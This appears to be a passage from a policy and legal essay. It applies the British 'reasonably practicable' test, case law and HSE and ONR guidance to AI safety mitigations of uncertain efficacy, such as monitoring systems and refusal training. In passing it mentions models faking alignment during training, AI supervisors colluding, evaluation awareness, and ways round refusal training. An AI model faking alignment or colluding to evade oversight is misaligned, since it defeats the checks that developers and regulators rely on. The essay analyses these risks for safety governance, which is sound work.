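Developers rarely rely on a single mitigation. Suppose two mitigations each miss 10% of harmful cases. If they fail independently, 1% of harmful cases get past both (0.1 × 0.1), but if they always miss the same cases, 10% do and the second mitigation adds nothing. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they coincide perfectly.

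The efficacy of a mitigation depends on which others are already in place, and this changes what the test requires. Suppose the developer has already installed a mitigation that removes 90% of the £5 million yearly risk, leaving £500,000. A second mitigation, also costing £2 million a year and missing 10% of cases, would remove £450,000 of that if its failures were independent of the first's, so the developer would have to install it at any *D* above about 4.4. If both mitigations missed the same cases, the second would remove none of the remaining risk, and the developer would not have to install it at any value of *D*. If mitigations tend to miss the same cases, a developer that measures each one alone and multiplies the miss rates will understate the remaining risk.

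Between these extremes, the answer depends on the correlation between failures, written *r*, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide. If both mitigations miss a share *q* of cases, the share that gets past both is

*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation among AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two styles of instruction. The average correlation among these was 0.21, so the ten supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

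These were judges of answer quality, not safety filters, so the figures may not carry over. If they did, two mitigations that each miss 10% of cases would both miss about 6% at a correlation of 0.56, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The second mitigation in the example would then be worth about £200,000 a year instead of £450,000, and would be borderline even at *D* = 10.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found more shared errors among models from the same company, but it also found more among accurate models in general. Hossain and colleagues got much more independent information by combining strong models with weaker ones, although the majority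 vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than that of the mixed group.

Training methods may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals during training. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven. They judged two related methods, one that replaces the human raters with an AI model and one that uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, vulnerable to the same five and to a sixth, because the AI systems involved might collude. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than experiments, and it leaves out monitoring. It gives a reason to doubt that one kind of training will catch what another misses, but it doesn't give a value for *r*.

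A developer also cannot find *r* by checking whether its models agree, because models that share a mistake will agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) discusses a check that needs no answer key. It looks for a model that asserts both a claim and its opposite, since the model must be wrong about one of them. The check misses shared errors that are consistent, because they produce no contradiction. To measure common-cause failure, a developer needs cases whose right answers it already knows, and it has to record which mitigations fail on each.

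### What it is worth to find out

When *e** falls inside the plausible range, a developer can pay for a study to narrow the range, and can use the same figures to work out how much the study is worth. Suppose the monitoring system's efficacy is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, with *D* = 1 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. At 0.1 it saves £500,000 a year and costs £2 million, a net loss of £1.5 million. At 0.9 it saves £4.5 million, a net gain of £2.5 million.

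Without a study, the developer should install the system, because the average of the two outcomes is a gain of £500,000 a year. With perfect knowledge, it would install the system only if the efficacy were 0.9. It would gain £2.5 million half of the time and nothing the other half, an average of £1.25 million. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth the difference, £750,000 a year, for as long as the result stays valid, which may not be long if the developer replaces its model every few months.

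Real studies are less reliable. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth £350,000 a year. One that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the developer would do best to install the system whatever the study found. In this example, a study has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to have any value. Statistical limits on testing make that hard to achieve for rare failures.

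At *D* = 10, even a perfect study is worth nothing for this decision, because the developer must install the system whether its efficacy is 0.1 or 0.9. The study could still inform another decision, such as whether the model is safe enough to release with the monitoring in place.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a real model that looks for flaws in X-ray images of welds. Three of the five authors are affiliated with HSE. The paper compared the model with human inspection and with a combination of the two, using results from 246 test images and illustrative costs for repairs and failures. For 100 welds with one serious kind of flaw, further testing of the model would be worth at most £5,107. For welds without flaws it would be worth nothing, because better knowledge of the model's reliability was not expected to change the choice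 of method. The paper concludes that testing should go where it will most improve decisions, which is not always where the uncertainty is greatest.

The weld example had advantages that AI safety mitigations lack. An expert can check whether a weld is cracked, and nothing in the example tries to deceive the model. But the principle also applies to AI developers, who could save money by not testing mitigations they must install anyway.

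### Losses without a bound

All of these calculations need a figure for *L*. In the 2025 essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers of the most advanced AI cannot supply one. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, but the views are their own. Bridge engineers can estimate the worst outcome because a collapse will not kill a billion people. AI developers themselves discuss human extinction, and experts disagree widely about how likely any such disaster is.

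As *L* grows, *e** shrinks towards zero. If the disaster in the example would cost £5 trillion instead of £5 billion, the monitoring system breaks even at an efficacy of 0.0004. With no limit on *L*, a developer would have to adopt every mitigation that removed any risk, whatever it cost, so the test could no longer separate a good mitigation from a nearly useless one. The developer would also have to reject any mitigation that might increase risk even slightly, and developers can seldom rule out such an increase.

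Putting a finite monetary value on extinction hardly helps with the calculation. Sunstein explains that American agencies value a life at about $9 million, because people will pay about $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. At that rate, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $72 quadrillion. If the chance of extinction were one in a million each year, the expected loss would be $72 billion a year, and a $2 million mitigation would break even if it removed 1/36,000 of the risk. But the result would depend almost entirely on whether the chance was one in a million or one in a trillion, which nobody can establish. The $72 quadrillion figure also ignores future generations, and it applies a value based on small individual risks to the death of everyone.

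Collman and colleagues still want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of each mitigation and the remaining risk they would accept, even if the numbers are guesses. They point out that a 20% chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 0.2% chance. They expect honest estimates to show a high risk and unreliable mitigations, and they think a developer should halt any approach whose risks exceed its benefits. Their objection is therefore a reason not to rely on a convenient value of *L*, but they ask for the same estimate of efficacy that the reasonably practicable test needs.

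Regulators in other industries often deal with very large losses by setting an upper limit on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how this works alongside ALARP. A company may not proceed while the risk is above the limit, however expensive it would be to reduce, and the usual ALARP comparison applies once the risk is below it. In the British nuclear industry, for example, the limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Such a limit removes the need to put a price on extinction, since the company only has to show that the disaster is improbable enough.

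But the developer still has to estimate the probability, and efficacy matters more than before. A limit of 1 in 10,000, which would work like the acceptable levels that developers set under the EU's Code of Practice, would require the monitoring system to remove 90% of the risk. That is the top of its plausible range, so the developer could not release the model, even though the system might be good enough. Society would lose whatever benefits the model would have brought.

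Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide such questions alone. They also warn that a strict limit rewards companies for producing low estimates, and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. For now, they would use risk limits mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. The limit itself is also hard to choose. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

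A regulator could instead refuse to count a mitigation until the developer had shown that it worked. In the decision to release a model, *e* would then be zero for any unproven mitigation. The developer would have a strong reason to pay for good studies, because a release might depend on them. It would also have a reason to prefer controls with a known failure rate, such as a conventional cut-out, over another round of safety training.

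This rule would sometimes block a model that was safe enough, because a mitigation that removes half the risk would get no credit until somebody proved that it did. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as proof. The rule must cover only the decision to release a model. If it also covered the decision to install a mitigation, a developer could avoid the £2 million cost of monitoring by never testing whether monitoring works.

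## Court decisions on precautions of doubtful effect

Judges have often had to decide whether a company should have taken a precaution when nobody could say how well it would have worked. They ask whether the company had a good reason to leave the precaution out, and they rarely put a number on its efficacy. If the evidence does not settle the matter, the side with the burden of proof loses. Which side bears that burden depends on the country and on whether the case is criminal or civil, so courts can convict one company and clear another when the evidence is equally uncertain.

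### Roof supports that would have stopped some falls

In *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a danger much like the one in *Edwards*. A roof fall killed a man in a gypsum mine. The rock contained "slickenside", an unusual formation that nobody could detect before it gave way. The company tested its roofs by tapping them, but did not prop them. Regulations required the company to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road so far as was reasonably practicable. The claimant argued that it could have propped every roof.

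The House of Lords rejected the claim. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a later UK Supreme Court case about factory noise, summarises the reasons that one of the Lords, Lord Reid, gave. He began with the rule that an owner must take any practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. But this danger was very rare, and propping would have caused considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. Props would also have fallen well short of complete protection and given the miners a false sense of security.

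A court can therefore treat low efficacy as a reason to leave a precaution out. Lord Reid did not need to say how low the efficacy was, because the rarity of the danger and the cost of the props also counted against requiring them. *Marshall* therefore does not show whether a company could reject a cheap precaution against a common danger just because it works only some of the time. Lord Keith, another of the judges, doubted that any general test could settle such cases, and did not accept that liability depends only on the proportion between the risk and the sacrifice needed to meet it.

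A precaution can have negative efficacy if it gives people a false sense of security. Suppose props would stop 30% of falls, but miners who trust the props tap the roof less carefully, which raises the remaining risk by half. The risk is then 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it was, so the mine is slightly more dangerous with props than without them. A developer could make the same argument about a monitoring system that leads staff to stop checking a model's work themselves. The developer would need some evidence that staff behave this way, since almost any precaution might make somebody less careful.

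### Two company doctors

*Brown v Rolls-Royce* (1960) concerned a worker who developed dermatitis in a job that brought his hands into contact with oil. Other firms commonly gave workers in similar jobs a barrier cream to protect their skin. Rolls-Royce did not, because its medical officer doubted that the cream worked.

Brown sued for negligence and lost in the House of Lords, which did not have to decide whether the cream was effective. Other firms' supply of the cream was evidence in his favour, but it did not shift the burden of proof to Rolls-Royce. Brown still had to persuade the court that a reasonable employer would have supplied it, and the company could point to its doctor's advice in reply.

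An employer could also defend itself by supplying such a cream. A 1961 Court of Appeal judgment published by BAILII, a free online library of case law, concerns a woman whose work exposed her to an irritant in grease. Her employer had provided ample washing facilities, notices about the danger, and a cream that people then thought "at least to be some protection". The court found no breach of duty. When the value of a precaution is uncertain, it seems the law may accept an employer's decision either to provide it or not, if the employer has given the matter proper thought.

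In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a toolsetter's widow sued his employer after he died of a cancer caused by years of contact with mineral oil. The factory doctor knew that the oil could cause this cancer, but he had neither warned the men nor arranged regular examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick held the company liable.

British courts still use Swanwick's account of what a reasonable employer does. The employer must weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against "the probable effectiveness of the precautions" and their expense and inconvenience. The word "probable" means that an employer has to act on its best estimate and cannot wait for proof. Swanwick did not say what an employer should do if it has no basis for an estimate.

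Both companies employed a doctor, and the doctors' conduct helps to explain the different results. The Rolls-Royce doctor had considered a precaution and concluded that it was of little use. The doctor in *Stokes* knew of a danger but did not take simple measures that might have led the men to seek treatment sooner. An AI developer that rejects a common safeguard after its own researchers have tested it is in a similar position to Rolls-Royce. Its defence would be much weaker if it asked the researchers for their doubts only after deciding that the safeguard was too expensive.

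### A noise limit that the whole industry followed

A company that follows an accepted standard may not have to make the comparison. *Baker* concerned knitting factories in Derbyshire and Nottingham. A government Code of Practice issued in 1972 recommended that employers limit steady noise to 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. It warned that this limit would not remove all risk, because some people have more sensitive hearing. Mrs Baker worked for 18 years at about 85 decibels without ear protectors and lost some of her hearing.

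Employers could have estimated the risk from tables available since the mid-1970s. In 1982 the work studies department of one company, Pretty Polly, used an international standard to put the risk of hearing damage after 40 years at 10% for workers exposed to 85 decibels and 21% for those exposed to 90. The trial judge found that neither cost nor difficulty was a valid reason for failing to offer ear protectors below the 90-decibel limit. Because the risk was substantial and ear protectors reduced it cheaply, the formula would probably have required employers to provide them.

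The Supreme Court nevertheless decided by three to two that ordinary employers could rely on the Code until the late 1980s, when the terms of a stricter European directive became widely known. Mrs Baker's claim therefore failed. None of the employers had asked which of their workers were at risk or how large the risk was. The trial judge held that the Code relieved them of any duty to ask, and the majority upheld his decision.

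Lord Dyson, one of the majority, said that a code would not protect an employer if heavy lobbying had weakened it, if workers, employers and legislators in the field had all become resigned to the danger, or if it had fallen behind the science. The 1972 Code had none of these faults, since an expert committee had based it on measurements of hearing loss among workers. AI developers have no comparable measurements of how much harm refusal training or monitoring prevents, so a court would have less reason to defer to a code that recommended either.

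An employer that knows more than others may have to do more. Pretty Polly and another large company, Courtaulds, had realised by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels was harming some workers. The trial judge allowed them two years to act and would have held them liable from the beginning of 1985, five years before the others. He conceded that it was "not attractive" to treat companies with safety departments more harshly than companies that had remained ignorant. Lord Mance, also in the majority, would have treated all the employers alike because the two companies had discovered no new facts and had merely taken a different view of known ones, but he was outvoted on this point.

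This exception could matter greatly to the leading AI developers, which can study their own safeguards more closely than anybody else. A developer whose researchers had found a way round its refusal training could not easily defend itself by saying that every other company relied on the same method. The rule might discourage such research, but a developer that avoided the research could still be liable, because Swanwick's test also covers what an employer ought to know.

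Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. Lord Kerr thought the Code's warning should have prompted employers to find out how many of their workers were in danger. An engineer had testified that he always advised companies to keep to the 90-decibel limit, but that this was advice on complying with the Code and the law, not on avoiding foreseeable harm to workers. Lord Kerr thought employers should have asked about the harm, and that their experts' answer to an easier question did not relieve them of liability. A developer that reports only its score on a standard safety test is open to a similar criticism.

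The noise cases also suggest how long a company may wait for better evidence. In 1963 a government committee advised against legislating on factory noise, partly because nobody could yet estimate the effect and cost of general standards, but it considered voluntary action essential. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), Mr Justice Mustill held that shipyards that had offered no protection were negligent from 1963, because official guidance had by then explained the danger and "reasonably effective ear muffs" were available. He did not blame the yards for failing to act in 1951, when a new earplug reached Britain, because employers needed time to find a device, weigh its advantages and try it out.

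Uncertainty that justified a delay in legislation therefore did not excuse an employer that did nothing. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since the shipyards were much louder than the knitting factories and had a remedy that plainly worked to some extent. The comparison fits best for safeguards that are cheap and already available but whose exact effect nobody has measured.

### How much weight the "gloss" carries

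The "unjustified gloss" remark that Nail quotes against gross disproportion also comes from *Baker*. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had said there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before other considerations could outweigh the case for a precaution. Lord Mance called this a gloss because the statute required an employer to show only that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

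The remark has limited authority. Lord Mance had already decided that the factories were safe by the standards of their time, so he did not need to rule on what was reasonably practicable. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but did not mention the paragraph containing it. Lord Saville agreed with both in a few lines without discussing the point. Lord Kerr held that the employer did have to prove gross disproportion, and Lord Clarke relied on that part of his opinion.

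The disagreement matters more when efficacy is unknown. In the earlier example of a £2 million monitoring system, the calculation was conclusive at a disproportion factor of 10 but not at 1. If Lord Mance was right, more cases will depend on evidence that developers do not have.

### Who has to prove what

In British health and safety prosecutions, the accused bears much of this uncertainty. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a defendant charged with failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable. In ordinary criminal cases, the burden of proof is on the prosecution.

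David Davies challenged this rule after he was convicted over the death of a subcontractor at his plant hire firm. The European Convention on Human Rights presumes everyone charged with a crime innocent until proved guilty. According to the law firm CMS's note on the case, *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, the Court of Appeal found in 2002 that the burden on the accused was justified, necessary and proportionate. The accused must show that its defence is more likely than not to be true, rather than merely raise a doubt. Henderson Chambers' *The reverse burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions* (2021) quotes the court's concession that this makes "some inroad into the presumption of innocence". The question was considered again in a 2021 case, *AH Ltd*, but the burden did not change.

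The prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the safety standard was breached. The judges in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* warned that this is "not a formality". In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords explained that the Act covers material risks, which a reasonable person would recognise and guard against, and not trivial or fanciful ones. In a case about an AI model, the prosecution would therefore have to show that the model created a real danger. If it did so, the developer would have to show that further safeguards were not reasonably practicable.

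The House of Lords had adopted a similar rule for civil claims under the Factories Act in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1968). The majority considered, among other things, which side would find the point easier to prove. That reasoning applies well to AI, because a developer can test its own safeguards and an injured outsider usually cannot. But since 2013 injured workers in Britain have mostly had to sue in negligence, so the reversed burden of proof now matters mainly in prosecutions.

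The Australian state of Victoria puts the burden on the prosecution, as the High Court of Australia explained in *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012). Baiada processed chickens and hired one contractor to catch them at farms and another to drive them to its plant. During loading one night in 2005, an unlicensed worker was moving stacks of crates with a forklift when one fell and killed the driver, Mario Azzopardi. A jury convicted Baiada of failing to provide a safe working environment so far as was reasonably practicable.

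Baiada argued that it had hired experienced contractors and left safety to them. The prosecution replied that Baiada could have given them safety instructions. A majority of Victoria's Court of Appeal agreed that Baiada could have done this and checked from time to time that the contractors obeyed. The danger was obvious, the industry knew the necessary precautions, and instructions would have cost very little.

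The High Court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that hiring these contractors was not enough. Four of the judges added, in a joint opinion, that showing a step was possible and "might have had some effect" on safety does not by itself prove a breach. The law requires only the steps that are reasonably practicable.

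The dispute about efficacy was over how much Baiada's instructions would have added to what the contractors were already doing. A business that installs somebody else's AI model faces much the same question when it decides whether to add its own controls to the developer's. The High Court did not accept that a company is simply entitled to rely on its contractors, but it treated their expertise as relevant to what else the company should have done. The court ruled mainly on the directions to the jury and did not say how large an effect a step must have before the law requires it.

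In a negligence claim, the injured person bears the burden of proof. The table applies these rules to the £2 million monitoring system, which might reduce a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a £5 billion disaster by anything from 5% to 90%. It assumes no better evidence exists and uses a disproportion factor of 3 for the prosecutions and 1 for the negligence claim. Courts do not use such figures, but the example shows how the burden of proof changes the result.

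| Type of case | What must be proved about the missing safeguard | Result when efficacy is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| British prosecution under the 1974 Act | The accused must show that efficacy was probably below 0.13 | Conviction, if the prosecution has proved a material risk |
| Prosecution in Victoria | The prosecution must show beyond reasonable doubt that efficacy was at least 0.13 | Acquittal |
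| Negligence claim | The claimant must show that efficacy was probably at least 0.4 | The claim fails |

Lord Dyson remarked in *Baker* that the burden of proof decides few cases of this kind. Judges usually hear enough evidence to form a view. The burden is more likely to decide cases about AI safeguards, because both sides may call experts who cannot say whether a safeguard removes 5% of the risk or nearly all of it.

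The burden of proof also affects whether companies look for evidence. A British company that has never tested a safeguard has little evidence to support a claim in court that the safeguard was not worth having, as happened to the Coal Board in *Edwards*. In a negligence claim, not knowing whether the safeguard works may help the company, unless the claimant can show that the company should have known more.

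### Proving that the precaution would have helped

A negligence claimant also has to prove that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the injury. This makes it hard to recover damages when a precaution is worth having but usually fails. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 100, the monitoring system would break even at an efficacy of 0.04. At an efficacy of 0.3, a reasonable company would clearly install it. But after a disaster, the victims could show only a 30% chance that monitoring would have prevented it, so they would lose under the ordinary rule.

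The House of Lords relaxed this rule in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972). McGhee developed dermatitis after his employer sent him to work in hot, dusty brick kilns. There were no showers, so he cycled home with the dust still on his skin. Doctors could say that washing would have reduced the risk but not that it would have prevented the disease. The House held the employer liable because its failure to provide showers had materially increased the risk. One judge, quoted in a summary of the case, thought the difference between increasing the risk of a disease and contributing to it "far too unreal to be recognised by the common law".

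McGhee therefore won although nobody knew how well showers worked, but the House of Lords later limited the rule. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby had lost most of his sight, and excess oxygen was only one of several possible causes. The House refused to assume that the hospital's mistake with the oxygen had caused the injury. Someone harmed with the help of an AI model could face the same difficulty, since the attacker might have found the information elsewhere or succeeded without it.

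### Tugs, barges and seat belts

American courts have been less willing than the *Baker* majority to accept an industry's habits as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand still held that the tugs were unseaworthy. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

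Hand had good reason to think that the radios worked. He described a receiver as cheap and "reasonably reliable if kept up", and other tugs that heard the warnings had taken shelter. The case is therefore strong authority against companies that ignore a proven device because their competitors do, but weaker support for requiring a device whose value is unknown. *Brown* is more useful for such devices, because it allows a company to depart from common practice if it has good reason to doubt the precaution.

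Hand later expressed the test for negligence in algebra. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker, began to leak and sank. Its attendant was ashore. If he had been on board, he could have discovered the leak and called for help from nearby tugs, which had pumps. Hand wrote that a barge owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. He concluded that the owner should have had an attendant on board during the working day.

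Hand's formula matches the reasonably practicable test with a disproportion factor of 1 and an efficacy of 1. It has no term for how well the precaution works, so taken literally it would require a company to pay up to the full expected loss for a safeguard that removes only a tenth of it. The omission did not matter in *Carroll Towing*, because the court was satisfied that an attendant could have saved the barge. For a doubtful safeguard, the right-hand side has to be the reduction in expected loss, which requires an estimate of the safeguard's efficacy. Hand did not put numbers into the formula, and he explained that the probability would vary with the place and time.

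The US Supreme Court dealt with doubts about efficacy more directly in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the federal government had issued a rule requiring new cars to protect people automatically, with either airbags or seat belts that closed by themselves. The road safety agency expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers planned to fit almost all their cars with automatic belts, most of which people could detach and leave off. The agency said it could no longer be sure that the rule would make many more people wear belts, and it withdrew the rule before it took effect.

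The Court held that the agency had not justified its decision. All nine judges criticised it for failing to consider requiring airbags, which the agency regarded as effective. Five also thought it had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. Surveys showed that belt use had more than doubled in cars that already had automatic belts. The agency doubted that these results would apply to detachable belts in other cars, but it had not allowed for inertia. Someone who forgets to fasten an ordinary belt would still be protected by an automatic one, unless somebody had taken the trouble to detach it. The other four judges thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about the belts.

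The Court accepted that an agency may decline to adopt a safety standard, or withdraw one, because of serious uncertainty about its efficacy. But the agency cannot justify its decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty". It must explain what the available evidence shows and, normally, why it is acting before looking for more evidence.

*State Farm* governs public agencies, which must give reasons for their decisions, and does not directly bind private companies. Its reasoning would still be useful to a court if an AI developer pleaded uncertainty. The court could ask what evidence the developer had and whether a modest study would have produced more. It could also ask whether the developer had considered a better-understood alternative, as airbags were in 1981. A developer that doubts its monitoring could, for instance, prevent the model from taking certain actions.

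### From single injuries to catastrophes

Together, the decisions give a company some freedom to omit a safeguard that it has studied and has good reason to think weak, especially if the safeguard is also expensive or likely to make people careless. They are much less favourable to a company that omits a cheap safeguard only because nobody has measured its effect. None of them concerned an advanced AI model or a danger to thousands of people, and their reasoning does not always apply to losses on that scale.

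In *Marshall* the rarity of the danger counted heavily in the mine owner's favour. That is sensible when the worst outcome is the death of a few miners. If the loss could be a million times greater, a danger a thousand times rarer would still produce a larger expected loss, and even a weak safeguard might be worth its cost. The judges had no need to consider losses on that scale. Lord Tucker observed that a duty to make a mine secure does not require protection against "earthquake or an atom bomb", but he was thinking of disasters that strike a mine from outside, not ones the mine might cause.

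The courts could also draw on experience. Miners knew what props could do, other factories had used barrier cream for years, and scientists had tested the hearing of people who worked in noise. A developer trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened has no such record. The judges also didn't have to allow for evaluation awareness when they weighed the evidence.

Most of these rulings came after somebody had been hurt, when the court knew what had gone wrong and could ask whether a particular precaution would have prevented it. The same will be true of pending lawsuits over chatbots. Damages also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, which a catastrophe could easily exceed. Prosecutors under the 1974 Act do not have to wait for an injury, because exposing people to a material risk is itself an offence. A British court could therefore have to judge an AI developer's safeguards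 before any disaster, with no accident to show which had failed.

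## Regulators' guidance on weighing uncertain controls

British safety inspectors decide most cases without good numbers. HSE and ONR let them use calculations as supporting evidence but expect them to rely mainly on reasoned argument and on what competent companies already do. Some of the regulators' rules lead to clear conclusions about AI mitigations even when nobody knows how well the mitigations work. Others depend on long experience of a hazard, which AI developers do not have.

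### Limits on cost-benefit analysis

The usual disproportion factors date from the 1980s public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high. ONR still quotes these figures, and HSE lists them as rules of thumb. Neither regulator treats them as law, because the courts have never given authoritative guidance on when disproportion becomes gross.

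A factory whose staff work beside AI-controlled machines might start from a factor of 3. A developer whose model could help somebody build a weapon endangers the public, so its factor could be 2 or 10, depending on the size of the risk, which in turn depends on how well the existing safeguards work.

In the earlier example, the expected loss was £5 million a year and the monitoring system cost £2 million. If the model already has refusal training that removes 90% of the risk, £500,000 a year remains. An inspector might call that a low risk and use a factor of 2. Even a monitor that removed 90% of the remaining risk would then count for only £900,000, less than its cost, so the developer could leave it out. If the training removes only 10% of the risk, £4.5 million a year remains, and the inspector might use a factor of 10. A monitor that removed just 5% of that would count for £2.25 million,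 and the developer would have to install it. The unknown efficacy of the refusal training therefore affects both the remaining risk and the factor.

HSE expects companies to carry out a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the result changes. This matters most when a company uses the figures to reject a precaution. Suppose a developer rejects a £2 million mitigation because it puts the expected loss at £500,000 a year and the efficacy at 0.2. With a factor of 10, the benefit is £1 million. Raising either the likelihood of harm by half or the efficacy to 0.3 increases the benefit to £1.5 million, which doesn't change the decision. Making both changes increases it to £2.25 million, and the developer can no longer justify leaving the mitigation out.

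AI developers know so little about the size of the risk or the efficacy of a mitigation that they need to vary both estimates at once. They could then justify rejecting few mitigations, except those that cost more than ten times the highest plausible value of the whole risk.

Under HSE's rules, a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument for a decision, and a company cannot use one to undermine existing standards and good practice. ONR adds that such an analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. A developer therefore can't drop a monitoring system solely because its cost-benefit analysis uses a low figure for *e*. It also needs a technical reason, such as evidence that the monitor has no access to the files through which the harm would occur.

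ONR is fairly strict about what a company may count as a cost. It allows lost profit, but only the loss that the precaution causes. If a new classifier delays a product launch by two weeks, the developer can count two weeks' profit, unless the launch would have been that late anyway. Companies must also leave out costs and risks that fall outside their own business. If a developer argued against a safeguard because a less careful rival would take its customers, the argument would probably fail on this ground, even if the prediction was correct. Misuse by customers does count as a risk if the developer can foresee it and do something to reduce it.

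### Asking what more a company could do

Answering ONR's two questions, what more the company could do and why it should not do it, requires a mainly qualitative judgement. For a new or complex risk, ONR expects the company to start with the safest option and work down. The company should record every option it considered, including partial measures and combinations, and explain its choice. Sometimes it should introduce a quick, simple measure first and a fuller one later.

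ONR also prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. Among controls, it prefers robust engineered protection to administrative rules that people have to follow.

Suppose a company wants a model to maintain its computer network. Giving the model no access would be safest, but the company could reasonably reply that the model would then be useless for the job. It would have more trouble explaining why the model needs permission to delete backups. If the company removes that permission, the model cannot use it to destroy the backups, whatever instructions it receives and however it behaved in testing. The company can therefore put removing the permission ahead of more refusal training, even without a figure for how effective either would be.

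Refusal training is hard to place in ONR's order of controls. It is part of the product, like a guard on a machine, but like staff training, it only makes a safe response more likely. Until there is better evidence, an inspector would have good reason to group it with the weaker controls.

The two questions are less useful for choosing between similar measures, such as two monitoring systems, or for deciding when a developer has added enough measures. But the common excuse that nobody knows whether a measure works does not answer the second question, because ONR wants to know why the measure would be grossly disproportionate. If the measure is cheap, the developer has to show that its benefit would be tiny or that it would create new risks.

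### When HSE leans towards precaution

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the main British guide to the principles behind these decisions, includes a procedure for handling uncertainty. If assessors know enough about the likelihood of an accident and its consequences, they carry out an ordinary risk assessment. As the likelihood becomes harder to estimate, they give more weight to the consequences, especially if these would be serious or irreversible. When the consequences are unclear, they construct credible scenarios and draw on experience of similar hazards. The less they know, the more cautious their assumptions should be. Where serious harm is possible, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying precautions.

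A disaster involving an advanced AI model would fall where HSE recommends the most caution, since its likelihood is very uncertain and its consequences could be irreversible. This gives a developer a strong reason to take precautions but doesn't show which ones to take. HSE built the procedure to handle uncertainty about likelihood and consequences, not about whether a control works. An assessor can be cautious about a hazard by assuming it is real, but being cautious about a control can mean assuming either that it works or that it fails, depending on the decision, as the discussion of the EU rules showed.

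Scenarios can still help. Suppose the developer describes a skilled attacker who spreads a request over many weeks and several accounts, then asks whether each mitigation would stop this person. A classifier that reads one message at a time might never detect anything suspicious, whereas a monitoring system that links accounts would have some chance. The developer still has no figure for *e*, but it has learned that one mitigation does little against this attacker. The method covers only the scenarios on the developer's list, and an attacker may think of one that the developer missed.

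### Does relevant good practice exist for AI?

HSE uses relevant good practice as the baseline for any further decision. ONR says "good" means good enough to reduce the risk to the level the law requires, so good practice may not be the best practice available. "Relevant" means the practice suits the circumstances. No statute mentions relevant good practice, and a company may use another method if it meets the legal duty.

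ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes of Practice, which have a special legal status, come first, followed by guidance that regulators publish. Other written sources, such as standards and advice from industry bodies, come third, and unwritten but well-established practices come last.

Little of the existing good practice for AI would rank near the top of this list. The guidance that HSE planned for 2026/27 would belong in the second group. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models would probably belong in the third, since it is not an Approved Code in the British sense. So would the technical standards that European bodies are still writing. RLHF and refusal training could reasonably be called established unwritten practice, because the large developers commonly use them.

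Even a widely used practice is "good" in ONR's sense only if companies that follow it normally reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. To judge whether refusal training meets this test, an inspector would need to know roughly what it achieves. The practice must also be relevant to the application. A method that makes a chatbot polite and cautious may be of little use when a model controls industrial valves.

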